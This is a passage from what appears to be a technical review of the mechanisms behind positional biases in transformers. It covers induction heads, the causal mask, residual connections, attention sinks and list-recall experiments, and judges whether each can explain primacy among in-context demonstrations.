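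To see the mechanism in the weights, Bietti and colleagues built a simplified model in which most matrices stayed frozen at random values. Write e(k) for the input vector of character *k*, u(k) for its output vector and pₜ for the vector that encodes position *t*. R₁ and R₂ are frozen random matrices (R₁ is the product W_O¹W_V¹, and R₂ is W_V²). Multiplying e(a) by R₁ gives a new vector that barely overlaps with e(a), so it can serve as a separate tag for "the preceding character is *a*". Three trainable matrices then do the work:

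- **Previous-token matrix:** W_K¹ = Σₜ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ, with *t* running from 2 to the length of the sequence. It pairs each position with the one before.
- **Matching matrix:** W_K² = Σₖ e(k) [R₁e(k)]ᵀ, with *k* running over the possible triggers. It pairs each trigger with its own tag.
- **Output matrix:** W_O² = Σₖ u(k) [R₂e(k)]ᵀ, with *k* running over all characters. It turns a retrieved character into a prediction of that character.

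Suppose "a" stands at position 10, "b" at position 11, and "a" again at position 40:

1. In the first layer, the previous-token matrix gives position 11 a high score for position 10. The head copies "a" from there in its tagged form, R₁e(a), and the residual connection adds it to the vector for "b". That vector now holds both "b" and the tag.
2. In the second layer, the "a" at position 40 searches for the tag R₁e(a) through the matching matrix. It finds the tag at position 11 and retrieves R₂e(b).
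3. The output matrix turns R₂e(b) into u(b), which raises the score of "b" as the next character.

A separate feed-forward matrix stores the global pairs in the same way, as a sum of outer products weighted by the logarithm of each pair's frequency.

These formulas describe a solution that would work, but training was not guaranteed to find it. To check whether it did, Bietti and colleagues measured recall, the share of intended pairs for which the trained matrix gives the right partner the highest score. The trained matrices came close to the intended ones. Recall behaved similarly in a more realistic version with every weight trainable, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and normalisation. When each layer had four heads, one head in the first layer did most of the attending to the previous character, while several heads in the second layer shared the matching.

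### The order in which the matrices form

The mechanism forms during training from the output backwards. Bietti and colleagues froze some matrices for the first 300 training steps to see which could be learned without the others. The two attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix learned the right pairs on its own, although the model's accuracy stayed poor. Of the two attention matrices, the matching matrix was easier to learn first.

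The output matrix can start learning before the attention matrices do because of a small regularity in the data. At first, the final character attends about equally to the whole sequence and receives an average of everything in it. If the right answer is "b", that average must contain a "b", because one followed the trigger earlier, while any other character is there only by chance. Over many sequences, this is enough for the output matrix to link a retrieved "b" with the answer "b". Attending more to the right "b" then improves the prediction, so the attention matrices can start learning too. Bietti and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the task, one gradient step on each matrix in this order produces the intended memories.

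When everything was trained together, the model learned the global pairs before the induction head. Fewer, rarer or random triggers further slowed learning of the induction head.

### Faster learning at early positions

The previous-token matrix stores a separate pair for each position, from 2 with 1 up to 256 with 255. Bietti and colleagues found that it learned the pairs for positions below 64 much faster than those for later positions. This is the closest result to primacy in the main text of their paper.

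Their likely explanation is that the head needs to tag the partner of each trigger only once, and a trigger's first appearance usually comes early. A character that makes up 5% of the text has about a 96% chance of appearing in the first 64 positions if each position is drawn independently. Most of the training signal for the previous-token matrix therefore comes from early positions.

An appendix gives a formula that contains a further reason. After one gradient step in the idealised task, the strength of the pair for position *t* is roughly

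strength(t) ∝ P(first trigger at position t − 1) / t

The probability matches the explanation in the main text. The division by *t* comes from the causal mask and the model's state at the start of training, when each character spreads its attention equally over itself and everything before it. The previous character therefore has a share of 1/*t*. Raising its score by a small amount raises that share by about 1/*t* of the amount, so late positions gain less from the same change.

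In the idealised task, the division by *t* accounts for the whole decline. All characters are equally common and the trigger appears exactly once before the end, so its first appearance is equally likely at every earlier position. Position 20 still gets nearly ten times the strength of position 200. In the experiments on Shakespeare's character frequencies, both the probability of a first appearance and the division by *t* favour early positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads form more slowly with longer contexts, as one would expect if the signal for each position weakens as the context grows.

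The difference persists after training. In the final weights, shown in another appendix, the previous-token matrix still has weaker pairs at late positions. The matching matrix has weaker pairs for capital letters, which are less often triggers. The output matrix is nearly even, as expected when every character is equally likely to be a trigger's partner. In all three matrices, a pair's strength depends on how much it was needed during training.

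A model with these weights could use early information better than late information. If "a" and its partner "b" first appear at positions 200 and 201, and the pair stored for position 201 is weak, "b" gets only a faint tag and the model may not find it when "a" next appears. At positions 10 and 11, the same characters would cause no trouble. Cobbina and Zhou therefore have some basis for citing the paper, but the link to primacy bias is their own inference. Relying on the first appearance also does no harm in this task, because a trigger has the same partner throughout the sequence. In the film prompt, however, each review has its own label, so a model that used only the first would lose the other three.

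### Relative position encodings remove most of the effect

The previous-token matrix has separate pairs for early and late positions only because the model uses absolute position encodings, which give each position its own vector. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025; first released in December 2024), replaces absolute encodings with relative ones, which describe how far back a token is. "One step back" then has the same vector at every position.

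The 2023 paper repeats the derivation with this change. The matrix now links each character to "one step back". The strength of the link is a sum over all positions in the training sequences, so it no longer depends on where the character appears. What the model learns from a trigger at position 10 therefore also helps it at position 200.

Their experiments agreed with the derivation. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 characters and measured recall for the previous-token matrix. The relative version stored over 90% of the intended pairs. The absolute version failed on most pairs beyond position 128, although its training sequences extended to 256. Wang and Sato also trained both versions on sequences of 128 characters and tested them on sequences of 256:

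| Position encoding | Accuracy, positions up to 128 | Accuracy, positions up to 256 | Attention score, up to 128 | Attention score, up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.951 | 0.934 |

With absolute encodings, the attention score of the previous-token head fell by almost two thirds, but accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. This supports Bietti and colleagues' explanation. A model that tags a trigger's partner early rarely needs to do so again, so a poor memory for late positions does limited harm on this task. It would matter most in a sequence where the trigger first appeared after position 128.

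Relative encodings also have a drawback. The model links "one step back" to particular characters, so the induction head does not work for characters that never occurred in training. With absolute encodings, the head can still attend to the previous character, whatever it is. Wang and Sato also show that an induction head is possible without position encoding if the model has three layers.

They then asked what happens when a sequence gives the same trigger two different partners, each once. This is closer to a set of demonstrations that disagree. Take a model with relative encodings whose stored pairs all have a strength of 1, and call the positions of the two partners t₁ and t₂. Neither pair occurs in the training data, so global knowledge does not favour either. The tag on each partner has a strength of

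- e / (t₁ + e − 1) for the earlier partner
- (e + 1) / (t₂ + e − 1) for the later partner

where *e* is about 2.718. The denominators grow with position because the first layer's attention is weak and spreads over everything before the partner. This favours the earlier one. The later partner has a larger numerator because the trigger has by then appeared twice, and both appearances contribute to its tag. The later partner wins only if it follows closely. If the first partner is at position 10, the second has to come within 4 characters of it, and if the first is at position 100, within 37. Otherwise the model prefers the earlier one.

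This is a real primacy effect from an associative memory, and it occurs without absolute encodings. But it depends on the memory being weak. Wang and Sato also analysed a model with much larger strengths in the two attention matrices, so that each character attends almost entirely to the one before. The score that such a model gives to a partner *v* is approximately

log(global frequency of v after the trigger) + τ × (share of the trigger's appearances followed by v)

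where τ is the strength of the output matrix. Position drops out of the formula. If "positive" followed the trigger three times and "negative" once, their shares would be 0.75 and 0.25 in any order. On this point the model would behave like the ideal learner of the first section.

Trained models seem closer to the strong case. The relative version in the table had an attention score above 0.93. Wang and Sato also gave a trained model prompts that paired a capital city several times with one wrong partner and then several times with another. Across 1,000 prompts, the model's preference switched from one partner to the other when the two were about equally frequent. A strong primacy bias would have favored the first partner and moved the switch well away from that point.

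### Whether induction heads favour early tokens

Cobbina and Zhou make a related claim about induction heads in general. They cite *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) and a 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues as finding that transformers "disproportionately emphasize early tokens due to induction head mechanisms".

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random text. The head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. Neither condition depends on where in the text the earlier occurrence is. To score a head, they repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the head's attention to the matching places in all earlier repeats. A head that attended only to the first repeat would score about the same as one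 that attended only to the most recent.

Three other passages in the paper concern early text, but none describes a preference for it. One covers a test on the opening of *Harry Potter*. After induction heads formed, during a short phase early in training, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The earlier text influenced the prediction because it matched the current word and there was no competing later match.

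The paper also reports that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. This result concerns how well models predict tokens near the start. Testing for primacy would require measuring how much those tokens influence much later predictions.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention with a simple rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head would cause. Attention to the first token also appears in attention sinks, and the line-break test of Xiao and colleagues showed that it can be high even when the token's content hardly matters.

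Chan and colleagues' paper is an even weaker source for the claim. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes it as a study of how in-context learning depends on the training data, particularly on burstiness, the tendency of items to occur in clusters. Burstiness affects whether a model learns to use its context at all, but it does not imply that the model should prefer the start of that context.

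### From training speed to early demonstrations

If a language model gives too much weight to the first label in the film prompt for the reason Bietti and colleagues found in their small models, several other things must also be true.

The model would have to use induction heads to answer from demonstrations. Reasonable evidence supports this, though it is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from small attention-only transformers and found that almost all of their in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such tests for large models and relied mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time in training. They also found a suggestive case in a model with 13 billion parameters. The prompt listed lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or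 a colour with an animal or a fruit. One induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, which is close to what a model needs to do with demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues report no preference for the lines at the top.

The training text would also have to provide less training signal at late positions. It does in the artificial task, because each sequence has only a few triggers and they soon appear. Ordinary documents keep introducing names and phrases, so the model can also learn to tag tokens at late positions, such as where a character first appears on page five. None of the experiments here measured how first appearances are spread over the long texts used to train language models.

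Even if late positions ended up weaker, the difference would have to show within a short prompt. Bietti and colleagues compared positions below 64 with later ones in sequences of 256. The film prompt has fewer than 100 tokens, so most or all of its labels fall within the first 64 positions, which their model learned first. The formula predicts differences among those positions after a single training step, but according to the appendix, a large enough step makes the attention focus on the right position anyway. Whether a fully trained model keeps a useful difference between positions 15 and 60 is untested.

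When demonstrations have different labels, the earlier ones would have to outweigh the later ones. Wang and Sato derived this for a weak memory, except for partners that follow closely, and derived no positional preference for a strong one. Their trained models resemble the strong case but have only two layers, and Wang and Sato warn that the results may not carry over to large language models.

Position encodings are the most serious obstacle to explaining primacy bias by the early-position effect in *Birth of a Transformer*. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use absolute encodings, so the effect would be most likely to appear in them. Yet the GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues tested favoured late labels and late answers. Olsson and colleagues also found signs that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and moves one position forward, so it does not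 need each token to carry a tag for the one before it. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that Cobbina and Zhou tested use RoPE, a relative encoding. Wang and Sato used a simpler relative encoding, so their theorem does not strictly cover RoPE, but RoPE also has no separate entry for each absolute position that training could leave weak. The early-position effect is therefore a poor explanation for a primacy bias in those models.

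## Why a causal mask favours early tokens and residual connections favour late ones

Nearly every large language model has a causal mask and residual connections, whichever position encoding it uses. Both treat positions unequally, even in an untrained network. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to derive primacy and recency mainly from these two. They calculate token influence, or how much changing one input token changes the model's output at the final position, where it predicts the next token.

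### Four tokens and two layers

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. An untrained transformer behaves roughly like this because its random queries and keys give every pair of tokens nearly the same score. After one layer, each of the four tokens contributes 1/4 of the fourth token's vector, so no position has an advantage.

In the second layer, the fourth token again takes a quarter from each vector, but these vectors are now mixtures. The first token's vector still contains only the first token, which can attend to nothing else. The first token also makes up half of the second vector, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its total share is therefore

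1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 25/48

The same calculation gives the second token 13/48, the third 7/48 and the fourth 3/48. Each token still attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, but the first token now has more than half the influence because its content can reach the fourth token through any of the four vectors in the middle layer. The third token's content can pass only through the third and fourth vectors.

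Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the indirect routes between two tokens their runway, and point out that the receiving token has little control over it. The final token of the film prompt can give the first label a low attention weight, but it can't remove the information about that label that the tokens in between already carry.

Residual connections add a route that avoids this mixing. Suppose that each layer's output is half the token's own previous vector and half the attention average. The fourth token then keeps a quarter of its original vector after two layers without any help from attention. The shares become 49/192, 37/192, 31/192 and 75/192, which is a U shape:

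| Share of influence on the fourth token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52.1% | 27.1% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Two layers, half residual | 25.5% | 19.3% | 16.1% | 39.1% |

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) compares repeated attention to stirring paints together until they become one colour. Residual connections slow the mixing by adding back some of each token's own colour after every stir.

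The U in the last row is lopsided because influence falls steadily from the first token to the third and rises only at the final token.

### Longer prompts and deeper networks

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to long prompts and any number of layers. Write *x* for a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, so that 0.1 is a tenth of the way through, and *H* for the number of layers. With uniform attention and no residual connections, the density of influence at *x* is

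ρ_H(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer the density is 1 everywhere. Each further layer averages over the results of the layer before, which adds one more factor of the logarithm, and ln 1/x is large near the start and zero at the end. Adding up the density over the first tenth of the prompt shows how quickly depth concentrates influence there:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
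| Influence of the first tenth of the tokens | 10% | 33% | 60% | 80% |

To include residual connections, let λ be the weight on attention in each layer and 1 − λ the weight on the token's own vector. A route from an input token to the output may pass through attention in some layers and skip it in others. The binomial formula gives the weight of the routes that use attention in exactly *r* of the *H* layers, and these routes spread their influence according to ρᵣ:

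influence(x) = Σᵣ C(H, r) × λʳ × (1−λ)^(H−r) × ρᵣ(x), for r from 1 to H

The final token also receives (1−λ)^H from the one route that skips attention in every layer, and this term produces the recency. With λ = 1/2, as in the four-token example, the term falls to about one part in 17 million after 24 layers, and nearly all the influence ends up at the start. With λ = 0.1, it is still 8%. A deep network therefore has a substantial peak at the end only if each layer's attention changes each token only slightly.

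Chowdhury describes the middle of the prompt as a "dead zone" whose influence is of order 1/(H−1)!, which would be about 4 × 10⁻²³ for 24 layers. That formula leaves out residual connections, which give the middle far more influence through routes that skip most of the layers. In the untrained 24-layer network that Chowdhury measured, the lowest influence was about a hundredth of the highest.

### Collapse onto the first token

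Attention is roughly uniform in an untrained network, but a trained network attends to some tokens much more than others. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that primacy does not require uniform attention. In a network with causal attention and no residual connections, all the influence moves to the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the tokens contain.

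The proof assumes that the model's weights stay bounded. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so under this assumption every token gives each earlier token an attention weight of at least some ε > 0. In each layer, at least a fraction ε of the influence still held by other tokens passes to the first token. None of it comes back, because the first token attends only to itself. The influence of token *j* therefore shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j−1)ε)ᵗ, where *t* is the number of layers.

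A model may need many layers to approach this limit. If ε is 0.01, this factor for the second token is still 0.37 after 100 layers. Letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but does not prevent it. Causal attention may not be the only cause, since *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token also grows more dominant with depth in Mamba, which has no attention layers.

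Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the collapse. With ALiBi, a token at distance *d* has its score lowered by *m* × *d*. Wu and colleagues showed that the distance with the most influence after *t* + 1 layers is approximately

d* = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With *m* at 0.8, the value used in the experiments, the most influential token is between one and two places back after three layers and about 20 places back after 25 layers. In a long prompt, such a network would favour neither the first token nor the last. A similar trade-off holds for RoPE if the model mainly uses the slowly rotating parts of its vectors, but RoPE's pull toward nearby tokens is much weaker.

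Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on a task that resembles in-context learning. Each sequence had eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item whose label the network had to predict. In training, the item matching the query was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. In the test, they placed identical items in two positions and compared accuracy when the correct label was at one position with accuracy when it was at the other.

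Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the earlier position with every encoding tested. The first item had most of the advantage, and the middle and last items differed much less. ALiBi's decay reduced the bias considerably, and RoPE reduced it a little. Among the tests of the structural theory, this one most closely resembles in-context demonstrations, because it uses item–label pairs and measures accuracy. But the networks had no residual connections, which are supposed to produce recency.

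In these experiments, accuracy was U-shaped across positions only when the training data had a U-shaped bias. When the matching item was always first or last in training, two-layer networks with position encodings became most accurate at both ends. Networks with only a causal mask learned only the bias toward the start. Training on sequences with no positional bias, or with a bias toward one place, did not produce a U.

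### What residual connections change

Large language models do not collapse onto the first token, and a theory without residual connections cannot explain why. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add these connections and let the attention weight λ differ from layer to layer. They prove three propositions about a network with a causal mask:

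- Adding a layer never reduces the share of influence held by any opening stretch of the prompt.
- Giving attention less weight relative to the residual connection shifts influence toward the end.
- Adding a position encoding that favours nearby tokens also shifts influence toward the end.

The propositions assume that a later token gives any opening stretch of the prompt no more attention than an earlier token does. Individual attention heads can easily violate this assumption, but the averages that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured over many texts almost never did. In the models with RoPE, violations occurred in about 0.4% of comparisons and were tiny.

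They also found that influence collapses in the limit of infinite depth if the sum of λ over all the layers is infinite, but not if the sum is finite. Any positive constant λ, even 0.01, leads to collapse because its sum over infinitely many layers is infinite. If λ falls with depth as 1/t², the sum stays below 2 and later tokens keep some influence. We can't use the theorem to tell which case describes a real model, because a model with 36 layers always has a finite sum. But it does explain why two networks of equal depth can have very different profiles. With 24 layers, λ = 0.1 gives a sum of 2.4 and λ = 0.5 gives 12.

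A causal mask and residual connections do not guarantee a U shape, even when the assumption about attention holds. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample that meets all these conditions. It has three tokens, the third attending almost entirely to the second, and the second almost entirely to itself. With a total attention weight of 2 spread over many layers, each contributing little, the first token has 2% of the influence, the second 84% and the third 14%. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, similarly conclude that neither the mask nor the residual connections alone guarantee a U shape.

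Layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token's vector, may add to the recency bias from residual connections. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) attributes some of the bias to this step, and the effect appears in transformers without any position encoding. The other structural theories leave normalisation out or treat it as having the same effect at every position.

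### Measurements on untrained and trained models

Chowdhury tested the closed form on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B by measuring how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the output. The predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as expected, because rotating a random vector leaves it just as random. Influence was also U-shaped in untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers, although they use absolute position encodings.

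These results show that a U-shaped influence profile can exist before training. Chowdhury has less evidence that it survives training. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, influence averaged over 200 texts was still highest at the two ends, and the ratio between the highest and lowest values had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. The shape had also changed in ways the formula doesn't describe. High influence at the end now covered the final 10–15% of the tokens. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, sharp spikes appeared at the joins, so the model had learned to respond to changes of content.

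Herasimchyk and colleagues tested trained models more thoroughly. They ran ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text, for a total of 30 settings. Five of the models used ALiBi and five used RoPE or a hybrid of it. For each model, they estimated λ in every layer from the relative sizes of the residual and attention vectors. They then predicted an influence profile over 256 tokens and compared it with the measured one. They defined the distance between the two profiles as the average fraction of the text's length that influence would have to move to turn one into the other.

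| Prediction | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 |
| Fixed residual (λ = 1/2) | 0.60 |
| Measured λ in each layer | 0.09 |

The fixed residual does hardly better than no residual because, at these depths, λ = 1/2 also puts nearly all influence at the start of the text. Both are therefore weak baselines, and a flat prediction, with equal influence everywhere, would have been a stronger one. Since the attention-only prediction puts almost all influence on the first token, its distance of 0.62 means that the measured influence was centred about 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile is centred at 50%, so its mean distance would have been at least about 0.12, and possibly much more.

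The prediction also depends partly on training, because the λ values come from trained models. Chowdhury calls an earlier version of the argument partly circular for this reason. For the models with RoPE, the calculation also uses their learned average attention. The ALiBi predictions depend less on training, because they use only the mask, the fixed distance penalties and λ. Some are very close, with a distance of 0.02 to 0.04 for the 30-billion-parameter MPT.

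An intervention provides better evidence of cause. In six models, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual path unchanged. Their theory predicted that weaker attention would shift influence from the first 26 tokens to the last 26, and that stronger attention would do the opposite. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, 20 of them clearly, but most were smaller than predicted. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, weakening attention raised the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 2.3 percentage points, while the theory predicted 8.4.

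### Why layer-by-layer measurements show recency

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* seems to contradict this. It measures how much each position contributes to next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3, sliding a ten-word window along each text so that every word occupies every position in turn. Recency bias grew steadily with depth, while primacy bias was weak and mostly faded after the early layers. The last two words in the window would hold 20% of the importance if it were spread evenly, but they held about 30–40% in the early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer. Shuffling the words of a text hardly changed how importance was distributed across positions.

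Wu and colleagues, by contrast, proved that primacy grows with depth, but they meant something different by "depth". Their theorem describes how the influence of the original input tokens changes as a network gains layers. The layer-by-layer study measures the importance of the vector at each position partway through one finished network. By then, that vector contains information from earlier tokens.

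The four-token example shows how far apart the two measurements can be. Take the version with two layers and no residual connections, and suppose that all four tokens start with vectors that matter equally to the output:

| Where importance is measured | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 52.1% | 27.1% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Vectors after the first layer | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
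| Vectors after the second layer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

From the top row to the bottom, primacy gives way to recency, even though the first input token has the most influence on the answer. The bottom row is the same for any transformer that predicts from its final position, because no attention layer remains to bring in information from other positions. The growth of recency with depth in the layer-by-layer study is therefore partly inevitable, and it is compatible with primacy among the input tokens.

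The earliest layers allow a fairer comparison because their vectors have mixed the least. In those layers, the first two words of the window held more than 25% of the importance in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and the last two held 30–40%. This is a shallow U weighted toward the end, much like the profiles of Herasimchyk and colleagues, which were centred at about 62%. Phi-2 fits less well because its primacy was low throughout. A causal mask alone should produce more primacy, so training or another part of the design must have offset the mask's effect.

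The layer-by-layer study also objects that calculations from attention weights do not measure what a token contributes to the prediction. This is a fair criticism of the proofs alone, but Herasimchyk and colleagues partly answer it by comparing their calculations with two direct measurements, the gradient of the predicted token's probability and the change in the output when they blank out a token. Their prediction had a mean distance of 0.10 from the blank-out profiles, and the two measurements differed by 0.06.

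### From token influence to demonstrations

If every word, punctuation mark and line break is one token, the film prompt has 64 tokens, and the labels of its four demonstrations are at positions 11, 25, 38 and 51. With uniform attention, two layers and λ = 1/2, the structural theory predicts that these labels have 1.5%, 1.2%, 1.0% and 0.9% of the influence. The final colon, after the last "Sentiment", has 26%.

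The bare theory predicts only primacy among the demonstrations, because residual connections favour the final token, which belongs to the query. The theory therefore cannot by itself explain the preference for late labels that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. In trained models the peak at the end is wider, and in a long prompt the final 10–15% of the tokens could include several demonstrations, but something other than the direct residual route must widen the peak.

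Position encodings may be one cause of recency bias. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* traced recency bias among demonstrations in Llama and GPT-J to the effect of position on attention scores in the heads responsible for in-context learning. Reducing this effect made accuracy vary less across demonstration orders on all five datasets in both models. On SST-2, the standard deviation fell from 30 to 18 percentage points in Llama, but only from 40 to 35 in GPT-J. Either much of the sensitivity to order had another cause, or the correction was incomplete.

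A second difficulty is that a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer, as attention sinks do, or affect the answer while receiving little attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a small transformer for a problem in number theory. Input position 11 was among the two that received the most attention, but not among the ten with the largest effect when the researchers altered the model's internal activations. Position 31 had the largest effect and received almost no attention. Attention maps are therefore weak evidence about which demonstrations a model uses.

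The gradient measurements give the size of a token's effect but not its direction, so a label that pushes the model toward the wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes equally strongly toward the right answer. Extra influence for the first label can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the query and the model's other biases. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues say that their profiles predict accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval for future work.

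Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this link is weak. Most of their models had serious trouble with a maths problem in the middle of the prompt only when the surrounding problems had no solutions. The architecture was the same in both cases, so a fixed influence profile can't explain the difference. Measurements averaged over ordinary text are also a poor guide to the influence of a token that is crucial to the task, because learned attention can single it out wherever it is.

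In real prompts, a start-of-text marker, a system prompt and the task instructions usually come before the first demonstration. In the two-layer calculation, the film prompt's first label has 70% more influence than its last, but adding 200 tokens of instructions at the start reduces this advantage to 8%. In a 24-layer version with λ = 0.1, the advantage shrinks from more than fourfold to about 1.2-fold. This happens because the instructions occupy the favoured positions, and all four demonstrations sit close together in the last quarter of the prompt. If the first demonstration is influential because of the causal mask, lengthening the instructions should therefore weaken the effect, even if the demonstrations and their order stay the same.

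## List-recall tests: which kinds of model show primacy

The structural theories trace primacy to the causal mask, but primacy could also come from attention itself or from the training text. An ordinary language model has all three, so their effects are hard to separate. Recall tests are simple enough to run on small models that lack one of them. If a network without attention shows primacy, attention is not essential to it. Testing a model that reads the list in both directions can show whether left-to-right processing matters, and a model trained only on random lists cannot have learned the bias from human writing.

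### Transformers trained on nothing but lists

Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from random starting weights on 100,000 lists of 64 nouns. They used three tasks:

- In free recall, the model outputs every noun in the list, in any order. All positions matter equally.
- In running span, it outputs only the last *n* nouns, with *n* drawn at random from 1 to 7. Every trial asks for the final noun, one trial in seven asks for the seventh from the end, and none asks for anything earlier.
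- In the combined task, it does both with the same list.

The running span task produced recency, as its demands would suggest. In free recall, all three models were nearly perfect at every position, so their accuracy curves were flat. Salvatore and colleagues report primacy for this task in the order of the output, because the models tended to begin with the first noun and move forward through the list. In the combined task, the accuracy curves of both GPT-2 models became U-shaped, while Llama stayed nearly perfect but began its recall at either end of the list.

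Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a uniform demand on memory produces primacy, a demand for recent items produces recency, and language models show both because they face both demands when trained on text. The claim about primacy is weaker than it sounds, because under the uniform demand alone the transformers recalled the first noun sooner than the thirtieth but hardly more reliably. Starting at the beginning may simply be a good way to get through a long list, and the paper cites an analysis of human free recall that reaches this conclusion.

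A second set of experiments showed the same pattern. The model saw 64 symbols, then a short run of them followed by blanks, and had to fill in what came next in the list. Accuracy was close to its ceiling whether the runs came evenly from the whole list or mostly from the end. It became U-shaped across the list only when each trial included one run of each kind. In both tasks, early items gained an accuracy advantage only when training also put extra weight on late ones. Perhaps the extra demand left less capacity for the rest of the list, and this reduced accuracy least at the start.

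This result is still interesting because nothing in the training favoured the start, whereas Wu and colleagues obtained a U-shaped curve only when the training data favoured both ends.

### A recurrent network and T5

To find out why the start of a list has an advantage, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other models on free recall. One was a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and merges each item into a running state. The other was T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every token attend to the tokens both before and after it. A decoder then writes the answer.

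The recurrent network showed strong primacy. Its recall was nearly perfect near the start of the list, and it usually began recall with the first item. T5 had a flat accuracy curve and was about equally likely to begin recall at any position. Salvatore and colleagues infer that primacy requires left-to-right processing as well as a uniform demand on memory.

Two models provide limited evidence, and these two differ in more than the direction of reading. The recurrent network has to fit 64 items into a fixed-size state, while T5's decoder can attend to all of them. If that state fills up, the network might favour early items just because they were stored first. Changing only the attention mask in one transformer would be a cleaner test.

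They also tested attention sinks by disrupting every layer in which the first token received, on average, more than 0.8 of the attention of the tokens that could attend to it. They disrupted these whole layers with dropout, which randomly zeroes part of a layer's numbers. In free recall, performance fell most at the first position but also dropped across the rest of the list. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curves. Running span performance did not change significantly.

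So the attention sink matters for recall in these small models, but it isn't clear that it favours the start of the list. Salvatore and colleagues found that disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall across the whole list, while disrupting attention to any other position harmed recall only there and at neighbouring positions. That would fit a sink that helps the model search the whole list. Performance on running span may also have held up because the task is easier, since it never requires more than seven items.

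### Primacy in attention heads, serial recall in the output

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on Wikipedia and web text and examined their individual attention heads. They gave each model 500 common tokens in random order, then the same sequence again. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention each head gave to tokens in the first copy, according to their distance, or lag, from the matching token. A lag of +1 means the token just after the match.

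High attention at large negative lags indicates primacy, and high attention at large positive lags indicates recency. A peak around zero indicates contiguity, which in human recall is the tendency to remember an item's neighbours after remembering the item itself.

The heads showed all three patterns. In the models trained on Wikipedia, layers near the input typically showed primacy and recency, while layers near the output typically showed recency and contiguity. Contiguity was much narrower than in people, extending only forward and mostly fading within two to four tokens.

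These profiles can change a lot without much effect on what a model predicts. Mistry and colleagues trained five versions of the smaller GPT-2 with position encodings scaled from zero to twice their usual strength. The average recency slope of the induction heads rose from 0 to 0.0053, but perplexity was between 19.7 and 19.8 in all five.

They also tested the models' output by showing 500 random tokens and then repeating one from the middle. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had followed it rose roughly tenfold. This is serial recall, which means continuing a sequence in its original order. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of the total, eliminated the preference for that token. Ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on web text.

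The ablation removed the preference for the *next* item, which is different from a preference for the first item. It therefore does not support Cobbina and Zhou's claim that induction heads make transformers emphasise early tokens.

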